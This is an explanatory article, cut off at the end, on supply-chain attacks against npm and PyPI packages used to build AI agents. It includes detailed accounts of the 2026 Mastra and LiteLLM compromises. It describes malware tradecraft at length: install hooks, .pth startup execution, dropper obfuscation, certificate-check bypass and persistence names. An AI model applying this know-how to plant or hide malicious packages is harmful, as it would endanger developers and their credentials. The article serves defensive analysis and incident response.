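# Supply-chain attacks on the npm and PyPI packages used to build AI agents

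## How a package reaches an agent project, and when its code runs

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a library or build tool, and the people who depend on it install that code along with the part they wanted. Developers install most open-source libraries with a package manager, a program that downloads packages from a public service called a registry. JavaScript developers mostly use the npm registry, and Python developers mostly use the Python Package Index (PyPI). Both accept uploads from almost anyone. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm alone has more than 3.57 million packages and 7.09 billion downloads a week.

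In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of packages that developers use to build AI agents, programs that let a language model act through software tools. The attacks exploited ordinary parts of the packaging process: the rules a package manager follows to choose what to download, the ways maintainers upload releases, and the several points at which a package's code starts to run.

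### Agent frameworks as targets

An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which a language model plans, calls tools and keeps state. A tool is usually a function, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. The framework gives the model a description of the available tools, reads the model's reply, runs the function named in the reply, and passes the result back. This repeats until the task ends.

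That loop needs credentials. Calling a commercial model takes an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. A tool that reads cloud storage or starts a server needs cloud credentials. Developers commonly keep these secrets in files in their home directory or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to every program started from the same session. If the same machine also releases software, as many build servers do, it may hold a publishing token, a stored secret that lets its holder upload releases without logging in interactively. Many ordinary web projects have cloud credentials too, but an agent project tends to have several kinds of secret at once because agents are built to act on other systems. This is an inference from how the software works, not a measured rate.

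Code in any installed package can usually read whatever the agent can, including its model key. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Small World with High Risks* that JavaScript has no privilege separation between packages and that Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser, has no sandbox. A small date-formatting library therefore has the same access to files and the network as the application that uses it. The same is true in Python. An attacker who controls any package the agent depends on, directly or indirectly, can take the model key without finding a flaw in the agent itself.

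Sometimes no person looks at the install command before it runs. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes how coding agents read a project's setup instructions and run the installs themselves, with the developer's permissions and environment. The developer then loses the brief chance to notice an odd package name.

### From a requirement to files on disk

A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest, which is `package.json` for npm and typically `pyproject.toml` or `requirements.txt` for Python. The listed packages are direct dependencies. They can require other packages, which can require more in turn, and any of these that are not listed in the manifest are transitive dependencies.

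The transitive part is usually much the larger. Zimmermann and colleagues built a graph of 676,539 npm packages, with data up to April 2018, and for each package $p$ they collected the set $\mathrm{ITP}(p)$ of "implicitly trusted packages", meaning everything that $p$ depends on directly or through others. On average the set had 79 members. They also counted the people behind those packages. If $M(q)$ is the set of accounts that may publish package $q$, the implicitly trusted maintainers of $p$ are

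$$\mathrm{ITM}(p) = \bigcup_{q \in \mathrm{ITP}(p)} M(q),$$

and the average size of that set was 39. It is smaller than 79 because one person often maintains several packages, which also means that one stolen account can open several of them. Recent papers still cite both numbers. They are eight years old, and Zimmermann and colleagues found the reach of individual packages and maintainers growing throughout the period they studied, so today's averages could well be higher. JavaScript is a heavy case, too: the core of Spring, a popular Java web framework, brought in ten other packages in their comparison, and the JavaScript framework Express brought in 47.

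A requirement can name one exact version, but more often it gives a version range. In npm's notation `^1.11.21` accepts 1.11.21 and anything newer below 2.0.0. The idea is that small fixes arrive without anybody editing the manifest. Malicious releases can arrive that way as well. Take a project that requires an invented package, `agent-kit`, at exactly version 2.3.0, where `agent-kit` in turn requires an equally invented `date-tool`:

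| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Project's manifest | `agent-kit` 2.3.0 | `agent-kit` 2.3.0 |
| Manifest of `agent-kit` 2.3.0 | `date-tool` ^1.11.21 | `date-tool` ^1.11.21 |
| Newest `date-tool` on the registry | 1.11.21 | 1.11.22, uploaded overnight by an attacker |
| What a fresh install downloads | `agent-kit` 2.3.0, `date-tool` 1.11.21 | `agent-kit` 2.3.0, `date-tool` 1.11.22 |

Neither manifest had changed. The developer had pinned the direct dependency to a single version, but this did not pin the version of that package's own dependency.

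A lockfile closes this gap by recording the exact version and checksum of every dependency, including transitive ones. A colleague who installs from Monday's lockfile on Tuesday still gets `date-tool` 1.11.21. If somebody had swapped the contents of that version in the meantime, the checksum would not match. But a developer who first resolves the project on Tuesday, or who refreshes the lockfile that day, writes the malicious version into the lockfile. npm also uses only the top-level project's lockfile, so a lockfile in the `agent-kit` repository does not protect people who install `agent-kit`. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a locked project also keeps using a vulnerable version after a fix comes out, until somebody regenerates the lockfile. They found that developers often preferred fresh versions to pinned ones.

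After choosing package versions, the package manager downloads an archive for each, checks it against any checksum it has, and unpacks it into `node_modules` for npm or `site-packages` for Python. A matching checksum shows that the archive arrived intact, but not who wrote its contents or why.

### Who can upload a release

On npm, the user who first publishes a package becomes its maintainer and can add others. Any maintainer can release a new version by running one command from a folder on a laptop. In this simplest arrangement, the package's security depends on the maintainers' personal passwords, email accounts and, if enabled, second login factors.

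A build server cannot enter a two-factor code from somebody's phone, so projects that automate their releases have generally given the server a publishing token. GitHub, which owns npm, has let maintainers create tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Anyone who copies such a token can publish from any computer until it expires or the owner revokes it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out a plan to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027.

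Trusted publishing lets a maintainer release a package without storing a publishing secret. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository, and which build workflow within it, may release the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues it a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow. The registry accepts the upload if the token matches what the maintainer registered. This method is often called OIDC, after the underlying standard, OpenID Connect. A thief who searches the maintainer's laptop will find no publishing secret there, but anyone who can alter the workflow or run code inside it can still publish. Maintainers therefore now need to protect the repository and its build.

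A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which repository and workflow built a release. It lets a user trace an installed package back to its source code. It doesn't establish that the code is harmless, because if an attacker slips a change into the repository, the release built from it still gets a genuine attestation.

Without an attestation, there may be nothing tying a package to its public source. Zimmermann and colleagues note that npm did not require a published package to link to a repository, and that the people with rights over the repository need not be those with rights over the package. Uploads also differ from source for innocent reasons, because many projects compile or compress their code before release. A developer who reads the code on GitHub may therefore be reading something other than what npm will install, and an attacker with an npm credential can publish malware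 without changing the repository. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's compromised credentials to release a version of `eslint-scope`, a popular JavaScript package, that tried to send local files to a remote server.

### When the code runs

A downloaded package is harmless until something executes its code. This can happen at four broad points, and npm and PyPI differ at the first two.

| Moment | npm | PyPI |
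|---|---|---|
| Installation | Lifecycle scripts; automatic compilation of native code | Build step of a source distribution |
| Interpreter start | No equivalent | Startup files in `site-packages` |
| Import | Top-level code of the module | Top-level code, often in `__init__.py` |
| Ordinary use | Functions that the program calls | Functions that the program calls |

An npm package can declare scripts named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and for most of npm's history the package manager ran them automatically for every dependency, with the user's full privileges. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling a component written in C++. According to npm's documentation, npm also compiles a package that defines no `install` or `preinstall` script if its root folder contains a `binding.gyp` file. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security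 now generally available* (2026) describes how code could run during an install even with scripts disabled, because a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm has required explicit permission for dependency scripts, builds triggered by `binding.gyp`, and Git dependencies.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined the most recent version of each package in a snapshot of npm's metadata from June 7, 2021, and found install scripts in 33,249 of about 1.49 million packages, or 2.2%. This is a poor guide to how many installs run a script, because one install can bring in many packages. If scripts were distributed at random, a dependency tree of 79 packages would have about an 83% chance of containing at least one. The true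 share of installs could be far from 83%, because scripts are not distributed at random and the 79 and 2.2% figures come from different years, but it is unlikely to be near 2.2%. Attackers can also add a script to a package that never had one.

Python packages come in two forms, source distributions and wheels. A source distribution contains the source and instructions for building it, traditionally a program named `setup.py`, and the installer has to run those instructions on the user's machine. Python's *PEP 427*, the design document that introduced wheels, describes this older process as "running arbitrary code to build-and-install". A wheel is a ZIP archive of files that the publisher has already built. According to *Binary distribution format*, the specification in the Python Packaging User Guide, an ordinary unzip program can install one. Because the files are already built and the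 format has no install hook, the installer only copies them into place. There has been at least one exception, a bug in pip, Python's standard installer, that let a malicious wheel overwrite pip's own modules and have them run at the end of the installation. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of package managers, records the bug, which pip 25.0 fixed.

Most known PyPI malware has used the build step. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled the malicious statements in a random sample of 370 packages from a collection of confirmed PyPI malware. Of the 2,962 pieces of suspicious code they marked, 86% were in `setup.py`. The sample includes only packages that somebody caught, and `setup.py` is a well-known place to look, so the share may be lower in undetected malware.

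Many victims never run `setup.py`, because when a popular project ships wheels, pip normally installs the wheel without executing that file. An attacker who has taken over such a project needs another way to start the malware, and can use a startup file. Python looks in `site-packages` for files ending in `.pth`, which mainly list extra folders to search for modules. For backward compatibility, Python also executes any line in these files that begins with `import`. According to Python's *site* documentation, this happens every time Python starts, whether or not the program uses the package. A wheel can therefore run nothing at install but leave behind a `.pth` file whose code runs whenever anyone starts Python in that environment. The `-S` switch turns this off, but it also stops Python from adding `site-packages` to its search path, so a program that relies on installed packages generally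 won't work with it.

Python 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, begins to replace the executable lines. A package can now ship a `.start` file that names a function to call at startup, whereas the old format allowed an arbitrary line of code. Python 3.15 still executes the old `import` lines unless a matching `.start` file exists, but versions 3.18 and later will ignore them. The change makes it easier for an auditor to see what will run. When the Python Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, the proposal behind the change, it asked for the text to acknowledge that the threat of an installed package running code at startup is unchanged.

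After installation, a package's code can next run at import. When a program loads a module, the language executes the module's top-level code, and a Python package's `__init__.py` runs as soon as anything imports the package. No installer setting affects this, because the user installed the package in order to load its code. Malware can also be placed inside a function, where it runs only when the program calls that function. A scanner that only installs and imports the package, then monitors its behaviour, will detect nothing odd. In an agent project, the framework may call the function on the model's behalf in the middle of a task.

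What malware can steal depends on when it runs. Malware that runs during installation on a build server can steal that server's secrets, which may include a token for publishing packages. If it runs when the package is imported or used, it runs inside the working agent and can steal the model API key and whatever data the agent is handling.

### Two routes to the victim

All of this requires the victim to download a malicious package first. Guo and colleagues divide the ways an attacker can cause that into compromising a package the victim already trusts and getting the victim to install the wrong one.

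Attackers can subvert a package without stealing a password. In the `event-stream` incident of 2018, the attacker persuaded the maintainer of a widely used npm package to hand over publishing rights, then removed the maintainer. An attacker can also get a malicious change into the repository and let the real maintainers publish it. Zahan and colleagues found that 2,818 npm maintainer accounts used email addresses at expired domains. Anyone could buy such a domain, receive the maintainer's mail and, unless the account required a second login factor, reset the npm password. Those accounts controlled 8,494 packages, most of them probably minor, since they averaged 2.43 direct dependents.

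The wrong package is usually a lookalike, whose name or metadata imitates a trusted one. The best-known kind is the typosquat, which relies on a misspelling. Neupane and others distinguished 13 mechanisms of name confusion across 1,232 documented attacks, in a study cited by Guo and colleagues. In a variant called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one, and the company's tools may fetch the public one instead.

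The defences described above work better against a malicious release of a genuine package than against a lookalike. A lockfile that predates the attack keeps out a malicious new release of a package the project already uses. It gives no protection when a lookalike is first installed, because it records the lookalike and its checksum. Trusted publishing makes it harder to steal the right to release somebody else's package, but the owner of a lookalike already has the right to release it, and can set up trusted publishing and obtain valid attestations like anyone else.

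An attacker with stolen rights over trusted packages can also add a lookalike package to those packages' dependencies. People who install a trusted package then get the lookalike too, without typing its name. In June 2026 this happened to every package in the npm scope, or namespace, of the agent framework Mastra.

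## Mastra, June 2026: an entire npm scope republished with a lookalike dependency

Mastra is an open-source TypeScript framework for building AI agents. Most of its packages are published under the npm scope `@mastra/`, and each does one job, such as storing an agent's memory or connecting it to a database. On June 17, 2026, an attacker used an employee's publishing rights to upload new versions of more than 140 of these packages in less than 90 minutes. The central package, `@mastra/core`, had about 918,000 weekly downloads at the time, according to The Hacker News (2026).

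The attacker added one dependency to each new version and left Mastra's own code unchanged. The dependency, `easy-day-js`, was a lookalike of a popular date library, and installing it could put a backdoor on the machine.

### How the attacker got the publishing rights

In its incident report, which The Hacker News quotes, Mastra traced the attack to a maintainer's computer. Somebody using a compromised LinkedIn account had contacted him and maintainers of other well-known TypeScript packages. "He was on a call and clicked a suspicious link," Mastra wrote, and the attacker gained control of his machine. On June 26 Mastra (2026) released a podcast episode about the attack, with a chapter titled "How they got in: a fake Teams call."

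The attacker obtained a publishing token. Mastra had always required maintainers to use multi-factor login on npm, but it "also allowed (mistakenly) token bypass", so the token worked without a second factor.

Mastra had also adopted trusted publishing. SafeDep, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, found that Mastra's genuine releases came from its build workflow and each carried a provenance attestation. But Mastra did not require attestations, and npm still accepted token uploads to the same packages. Setting up trusted publishing doesn't disable existing tokens, so the attacker needed only one of them to publish.

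Several companies' early analyses, including Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* (2026), said the attack came through a former contributor's account. Phoenix Security's *easy-day-js / EASY_DAY_JS_MASTRA_2026* gives the evidence for this: the account, `ehindero`, had published 15 early test versions of `@mastra/core` between November 2024 and February 2025, and then nothing for 16 months. Mastra replied that the account's owner was a "current, active Mastra employee".

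Mastra knows who works for it, so its correction settles the matter. The researchers' mistake is understandable because npm's records show who uploads a release, and people's accounts look inactive once a build workflow does the uploading for them. The correction matters because it changes which precaution would have stopped the attack: removing publishing rights from an account that no longer used them, rather than revoking access when people leave.

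The attacker may have controlled the account's settings, not just a token. Phoenix Security notes that the account's e-mail address changed from Gmail to Tutamail, an anonymous mail service. Mastra's podcast has a chapter called "The npm account takeover", which is consistent with this.

### A clean version first

The attacker had prepared the dependency a day earlier. At 07:05 UTC on June 16, an npm user named `sergey2016` published `easy-day-js` 1.11.21, a working copy of the date library `dayjs` with no malicious code. The real `dayjs` is downloaded about 57 million times a week, according to Microsoft (2026).

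In *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, written for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) found that the attacker had also copied the author's name, home page, repository address, licence and keywords of `dayjs`, and had chosen version numbers in the same series. Publishers fill in all of these fields themselves, but the attacker could not copy the npm account behind the real library or its history of more than 89 versions since 2018.

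Eighteen hours later, at 01:01 UTC on June 17, `sergey2016` published version 1.11.22, which added `setup.cjs` and a postinstall hook to run it. The main library file was byte-for-byte identical to the clean version's, so the date functions still worked.

The first Mastra package followed at 01:12 UTC. Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* lists the publication time of every release in the campaign. Uploads continued until 02:36 UTC, averaging one every 35 seconds, and the longest pause was just over six minutes. Likhith infers from this pace that a script was working through the scope in batches. The core packages were published first, followed by the adapters for databases, voice services and hosting providers.

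### How one added line selected the malware

The attacker's change to each Mastra package was this line in the list of dependencies:

```
"easy-day-js": "^1.11.21"
```

As with the invented `date-tool` above, npm chose 1.11.22. A second range often brought the developer to that line in the first place. Suppose a project required `@mastra/core` at `^1.42.0`, which was clean:

1. npm looked for the newest version that fitted and found 1.42.1, which the attacker had just uploaded.
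2. The manifest of `@mastra/core` 1.42.1 required `easy-day-js` at `^1.11.21`, and the newest version that fitted was 1.11.22.
3. npm unpacked `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 and ran its postinstall hook.

Developers who didn't specify a version got the same result, because the attacker's releases also carried the `latest` tag, which npm uses by default.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5996* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, records that `@mastra/agent-browser` 0.3.2 declared the date library `easy-day-js` as a dependency but never imported it in its compiled code. The malware could run without being imported because npm ran the hook during installation. The attack came a few weeks before npm 12 stopped running such hooks by default.

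Publishing a clean version first helped the attacker because a reviewer who noticed the new dependency line and opened the version it names, 1.11.21, would have found a harmless date library. The clean release also gave the package a short history. Likhith notes that a version range lets an attacker make later installs malicious without changing the parent package again, but the attacker didn't need that here. The malicious version, 1.11.22, was already on npm eleven minutes before the first altered Mastra package, so a normal fresh install of any altered package would have chosen it from the start.

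A lockfile made before the Mastra packages were republished protected a project by keeping it on the previous version of Mastra, which did not depend on `easy-day-js`. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, a guide from the security vendor Penligent, suggests that a lockfile made before `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 appeared could have held a project to the clean 1.11.21. Hardly any such lockfile can have existed, because no Mastra package depended on `easy-day-js` yet.

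### What the install script did

The hook ran `setup.cjs`, a 4,572-byte dropper. The attacker had made it hard to read by moving most of its text into a list of 40 encoded strings. Likhith found that the encoding used a shuffled alphabet and that the list had to be rotated by 34 places before lookups returned the right strings. The download server's address, however, was in the same file in plain text, which Likhith reads as a possible sign of haste.

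The decoded dropper is simple. It first turned off certificate checks in its own process. HTTPS programs normally check a certificate to confirm which server they have reached. Without that check, the attacker could use a server at a bare IP address with no valid certificate.

The dropper then wrote two small files to the computer's temporary folder. One held the path of the installed package, and the other held the name `easy-day-js` with the top bit of each byte flipped so that a search for the plain text would miss it. Likhith calls the first file a beacon that gave the attacker a map of affected machines, but the dropper only saved it locally, so a later stage would have had to send it to the attacker.

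The dropper then downloaded the second stage, saved it under a random name of 24 hexadecimal characters, and started it as a hidden background process that kept running after npm had finished. Finally, it deleted `setup.cjs`. In the decoded program that Likhith published, this deletion runs even if the download fails. If an investigator finds `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 with `setup.cjs` missing, the script probably ran, but the second stage may not have arrived.

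Likhith also installed one of the malicious packages in a test workflow on GitHub's build service, with StepSecurity's network monitor blocking unapproved connections. The monitor stopped the dropper's first call to its server, and nothing further happened. The test confirmed the dropper's behaviour in a real installation, but it could not show what the second stage would have done. Likhith guessed, based on what Mastra's users tend to keep on their machines, that it would collect environment variables, which often include model keys.

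### The second stage

Researchers later recovered the second stage, which Microsoft describes as a Node.js program of about 41 KB that ran on Windows, macOS and Linux. To restart each time the user logged in, it copied itself out of the project folder and used names resembling nvm, a common tool for switching between Node.js versions.

| System | What restarted the malware | Name it used | Folder |
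|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | An entry in the user's Run key, a list of programs that start at login | `NvmProtocal` | `C:\ProgramData\NodePackages` |
| macOS | A LaunchAgent, a background job that starts at login | `com.nvm.protocal` | `~/Library/NodePackages` |
| Linux | A user service under systemd, the usual service manager | `nvmconf.service` | `~/.config/systemd/nvmconf` |

The program file was named `protocal.cjs` on all three systems, a distinctive misspelling that defenders can search for. None of these persistence methods needs administrator rights, and all of them survive the deletion of `node_modules`. JFrog, a software company whose analysis Penligent summarises, found that the malware's exit routine on macOS could install the persistence mechanism, so stopping the process might have triggered the installation.

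The program also recorded the computer's name and architecture, the user, the installed applications and the running processes. It copied the browsing history of Chrome, Edge and Brave into a temporary folder and read it there. It also checked the browsers' extensions against a built-in list of 166 cryptocurrency wallets, including MetaMask and Coinbase Wallet. Microsoft points out that the attacker could use the list of applications to see which machines were worth more effort and which security products they ran.

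After sending its first message to the attacker's server, the program kept checking back for tasks. The attacker could make it run JavaScript or shell commands, change its settings, or exit. On Windows, it could also download a compiled library and load it straight into memory, without saving a file for antivirus software to scan. Microsoft judges that this library injected another payload into an ordinary command-prompt process.

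### What Microsoft saw on infected machines

Everything described so far about the second stage is visible in the recovered file. Microsoft, whose security software runs on many Windows computers, also observed what the operators did on some of the machines that made contact.

The attackers used the remote shell to fetch a second backdoor from a different set of servers. This backdoor, written in Windows's scripting language, PowerShell, erased the record of past PowerShell commands and turned off further recording. Then it gave the victim a 16-character identifier and reported the machine's details, including its antivirus products and whether the user was an administrator. After that it contacted its server every ten seconds, slowing to every three minutes when the network failed.

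The PowerShell backdoor had its own way to survive a restart, under the name `MicrosoftUpdate`, so removing the Node.js program would have left it running. At each login, a small file on the disk downloaded the rest of the backdoor again, which let the operators replace the malware without accessing the computer again.

The operators then set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the main Windows system folder and installed a service that started with the computer and ran under the SYSTEM account, which has more power than an ordinary administrator. These steps normally require administrator rights, so they would not have worked from every infected account. Microsoft describes the PowerShell backdoor as an escalation on "high-value targets" but does not say how many machines received it.

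### What the attackers took, and what they could have taken

Socket's detailed later study, as Penligent reports it, found that the recovered program recorded which cryptocurrency wallet extensions were present and in which browser profile, but did not copy the wallets' stored data. JFrog found the same. Researchers also did not confirm that the malware extracted saved passwords or cookies. Early reports went further and said it stole cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency*, for example, called it an infostealer that could harvest information from more than 160 wallet extensions.

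The evidence that the attack stole model keys is also mixed. Mastra said the install script was meant to steal credentials, and Microsoft mentions "automated credential theft" in passing. But Microsoft's list of the data the program collects includes only the wallet inventory, the browsing history and the description of the host, with no environment variables, key files or tokens.

The known evidence of theft covers only the inventory and the browsing history, but an operator who could send shell commands could read every file and key that the user could read. The recovered program would not show which commands it had received. The attacker may well have used the inventory to choose which victims to steal from. The safe assumption for anyone who ran the script is that the attacker had access to everything on the machine.

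The inventory also suggests why the attacker chose Mastra. The program looked for wallets, whereas one built to steal from agent developers would probably look for model keys first. The attacker may have chosen Mastra mainly because its packages reached many developers' computers, and less because those developers were building agents.

### How many packages, and how long it took

Published counts of the affected packages range from 116 to 145, and most can be reconciled using Socket's list of publication times. Of its 145 entries, 143 fall between 01:12 and 02:36 UTC on June 17. One of the other two matches the publication time of `easy-day-js` 1.11.22, and the other was uploaded the previous afternoon. JFrog also counted 143 Mastra packages, then added `easy-day-js` to make 144.

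Two other companies reported similar counts. Makari counted 141 in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, written for the security company Aikido. Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* has 143 in its headline, but its breakdown of 139 packages inside the scope plus `mastra` and `create-mastra` outside it adds up to 141. The best-supported figure is 143 Mastra packages.

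Mastra's figure of 116 is harder to explain. It equals the 110 releases that Mastra removed plus six that it could only mark as deprecated. According to The Hacker News, npm pulled the malicious versions of the most prominent packages, so Mastra may have counted only the releases it had to deal with itself, though this is a guess. According to Penligent's summary, however, Mastra gives 116 as the number of packages published with the stolen token.

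The sources also differ on how long the uploads lasted. Socket's list of 143 packages shows uploads over 84 minutes, starting at 01:12 UTC. Likhith gives a similar 88 minutes, with a last sighting at 02:39. Wiz gives 27 minutes, and Mastra's report gives 6:12 to 6:37 p.m. Pacific Time (01:12 to 01:37 UTC). Socket's list rules out both, since only 36 of the packages were up by 01:40. It also rules out Makari and Chainguard's window of 01:15 to 02:00, because 63 packages were uploaded after 02:00. Mastra's finishing time would nearly match the list if 6:37 were a slip for 7:37.

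### How Microsoft recognised the attack

Microsoft found the attack by looking at how the package `mastra`, the framework's command-line tool, was published. Every version up to 1.13.0 had come from Mastra's GitHub build workflow through trusted publishing. Someone uploaded version 1.13.1 by hand from the `ehindero` account, which had a new Tutamail address. The publisher of `easy-day-js` also used Tutamail, and both addresses ended in 2016.

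Microsoft then compared the two versions. The added dependency was the only difference between them, and Mastra's public repository contained no corresponding change.

A manual upload alone is weak evidence of an attack, since maintainers sometimes publish by hand when a build fails. A release with no matching source change is more suspicious, and here the only change was a dependency less than a day old. The same pattern appeared in package after package, and all of this was visible in npm's public records from the moment of each upload. The packages also lacked attestations, and SafeDep argued that an installer set to require them would have rejected every package in the wave.

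Scanners that examine package contents also worked quickly. Socket's scanner flagged `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 six minutes after its release, before the attacker published the first altered Mastra package. This protected Socket's customers, but npm kept accepting the attacker's uploads for almost another hour and a half.

### How Mastra removed the releases

Mastra learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC, more than an hour after the last upload on Socket's list. It contacted npm and outside researchers and began removing the malicious versions. According to Penligent's summary of Mastra's report, the maintainers had unpublished 59 packages when they lost access to some of the others, and they regained it only at about 05:15 UTC. They finished at 06:57 UTC, having unpublished 110 releases and deprecated another six that they could not unpublish. Deprecating a version attaches a warning to it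 but leaves it on the registry.

The exposure window was therefore at most five and three-quarter hours, and shorter for most packages. Download figures give only a rough idea of how many people were affected, because one install fetches several Mastra packages and build servers repeat their installs many times a day. Wiz puts the framework's downloads at more than 28 million a month, and Chainguard at more than 30 million. At its average weekly rate, `@mastra/core` alone would have had about 30,000 downloads between the attack and the end of the clean-up. An unknown share of those would have been older, clean versions pinned by lockfiles, and npm may have removed the malicious version before the clean-up ended, so the number of infected machines was probably well below 30,000.

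Even after the bad versions were removed, Mastra had to publish new releases under higher version numbers so that the `latest` tag would point to versions newer than the attacker's. It could not issue a clean `@mastra/core` 1.42.1, because npm does not let anyone reuse version numbers, including those of removed versions. Penligent found that Mastra's first proposed repair covered 131 packages, while Snyk counts 142 in the clean-up. Both figures describe the repair work, not the extent of the damage.

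Mastra also removed the token bypass from all its packages. Microsoft reports that the attacker no longer had publishing access to the scope by the time of its analysis.

### Sapphire Sleet and the Axios attack

On June 19 Microsoft attributed the attack, with high confidence, to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group. Microsoft has traced the group's activity back to at least March 2020. The group mainly targets financial companies, especially those that deal in cryptocurrency, and its main aim is to steal cryptocurrency wallets. Other security companies track overlapping activity under names such as UNC1069 and BlueNoroff.

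Microsoft's main evidence comes from the later part of the attack, where it found the same PowerShell backdoor, methods and control servers as in earlier Sapphire Sleet operations. The approach to the maintainer also fits, since the group often contacts people on LinkedIn and sends them links to fake video meetings. The backdoor and servers are much stronger evidence, because many criminals use LinkedIn and fake meetings, but one group would rarely share a working control server with another. Outsiders can't fully verify the comparison because it relies on Microsoft's records of earlier intrusions.

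Other researchers reached a similar view by comparing the attack with one in spring 2026 on Axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. In that attack too, the attacker took over a legitimate maintainer's publishing rights, left the library's own code almost untouched and added a dependency that ran malware at installation. The dependency imitated a well-known library, `crypto-js`, and its publisher appears to have released a clean version first. Snyk, quoted by The Hacker News, says the dropper in both attacks skipped certificate checks, downloaded its payload from a bare IP address and then deleted itself.

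Kirill Boychenko, an analyst at Socket, told The Hacker News that this pattern was the strongest sign of who attacked Mastra. He contrasted it with another North Korean method, in which attackers pose as recruiters and give job-seekers programming tests that contain malware. But descriptions of the Axios attack had been public for weeks by then, so anyone could have copied its method. The similarity supports Microsoft's conclusion but would be weak evidence on its own.

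Amazon has since backed the attribution of the Axios attack. Muncaster (2026), in *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*, reported on July 31 that Amazon's cloud division had tied that attack and others on npm libraries to one North Korean group. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*, identifies the group as Sapphire Sleet and counts four attacks.

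The added-dependency method has also spread beyond npm. *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in August, attackers released a malicious version of `arrayref`, a popular package for the Rust programming language. The release added a new dependency, which fetched the malware from a remote server.

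## LiteLLM, March 2026: malicious releases of a library that agent frameworks depend on

On March 24, 2026, three months before the Mastra attack, a different group uploaded to PyPI two versions of LiteLLM that contained credential-stealing code. Many agent projects install LiteLLM, a Python library, indirectly as a dependency of another package. The attackers had probably stolen LiteLLM's publishing token through a compromised security scanner that its developers ran on their code.

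### What LiteLLM does and who installs it

Each company that sells access to language models has its own programming interface. LiteLLM provides a single interface to them, so a developer can switch models without rewriting the program. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that it connects to more than 100 models. Developers can call LiteLLM as a library inside their own program or run its proxy, a server that forwards requests from many programs and typically holds an organisation's model keys in one place. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, ships both in the same PyPI package.

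A library like this suits agent frameworks, whose users want to choose their own model. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists five projects that could install it as a dependency: CrewAI and OpenHands, for building and running agents; DSPy, for writing programs around language models; and MLflow and Arize Phoenix, for recording and evaluating what models do. According to figures from Daniel Hnyk, reported by the software developer Willison (2026), 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Anyone who freshly installed one of those packages while the malicious releases were available could receive the malware, as with the invented `date-tool` earlier.

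### From the scanner to the publishing token

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. It was first compromised in late February, when somebody exploited an unsafe build workflow in its GitHub repository and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar blames an automated agent called hackerbot-claw. The Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy rejects this in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), because Aqua found that the bot behaved differently from the thief.

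Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers kept some access. According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP supply chain campaign* (2026), they used one of Aqua's service accounts at 17:43 UTC on March 19 to push a new version tag, v0.69.4, which triggered Trivy's automatic release process. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows, to malicious code. Git tags can be moved, so projects that requested a version by its tag received the new code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) found that this code read the build process's memory, searched common locations for credentials and sent the results to a domain resembling Aqua's.

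In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that left its build system exposed to a malicious scanner. The security scan did not pin its version of Trivy. Every build step ran in a shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment stored long-lived publishing credentials, including those for PyPI, as environment variables. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, including a PyPI token, a GitHub access token and keys for dozens of model providers, though a vulnerability scan needs almost none of them.

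PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. How the token leaked is less certain. Boost Security found in CircleCI logs that every sampled run between March 19 and 24 had installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version, through APT, the Debian and Ubuntu package manager. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use `trivy-action`. Boost Security therefore suspects that a developer or some other build job downloaded the malicious version of Trivy directly or ran its Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs.

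Another possibility is that APT briefly served the poisoned version of Trivy to a run that Boost Security did not sample. Datadog's analysis lists Debian packages among the forms in which Trivy's release process distributed that version.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that the attackers bypassed the official build workflows and uploaded directly to PyPI, and the project's GitHub repository had no matching tag or release. SOCRadar also describes the poisoned build publishing the packages itself, which fits neither observation. LiteLLM at first suspected a hijacked PyPI account, but a stolen token would have been enough, and PyPI, which received the uploads, says the attackers used one. They very probably got the token through Trivy, although none of these accounts identifies the machine that leaked it.

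### Two releases, two triggers

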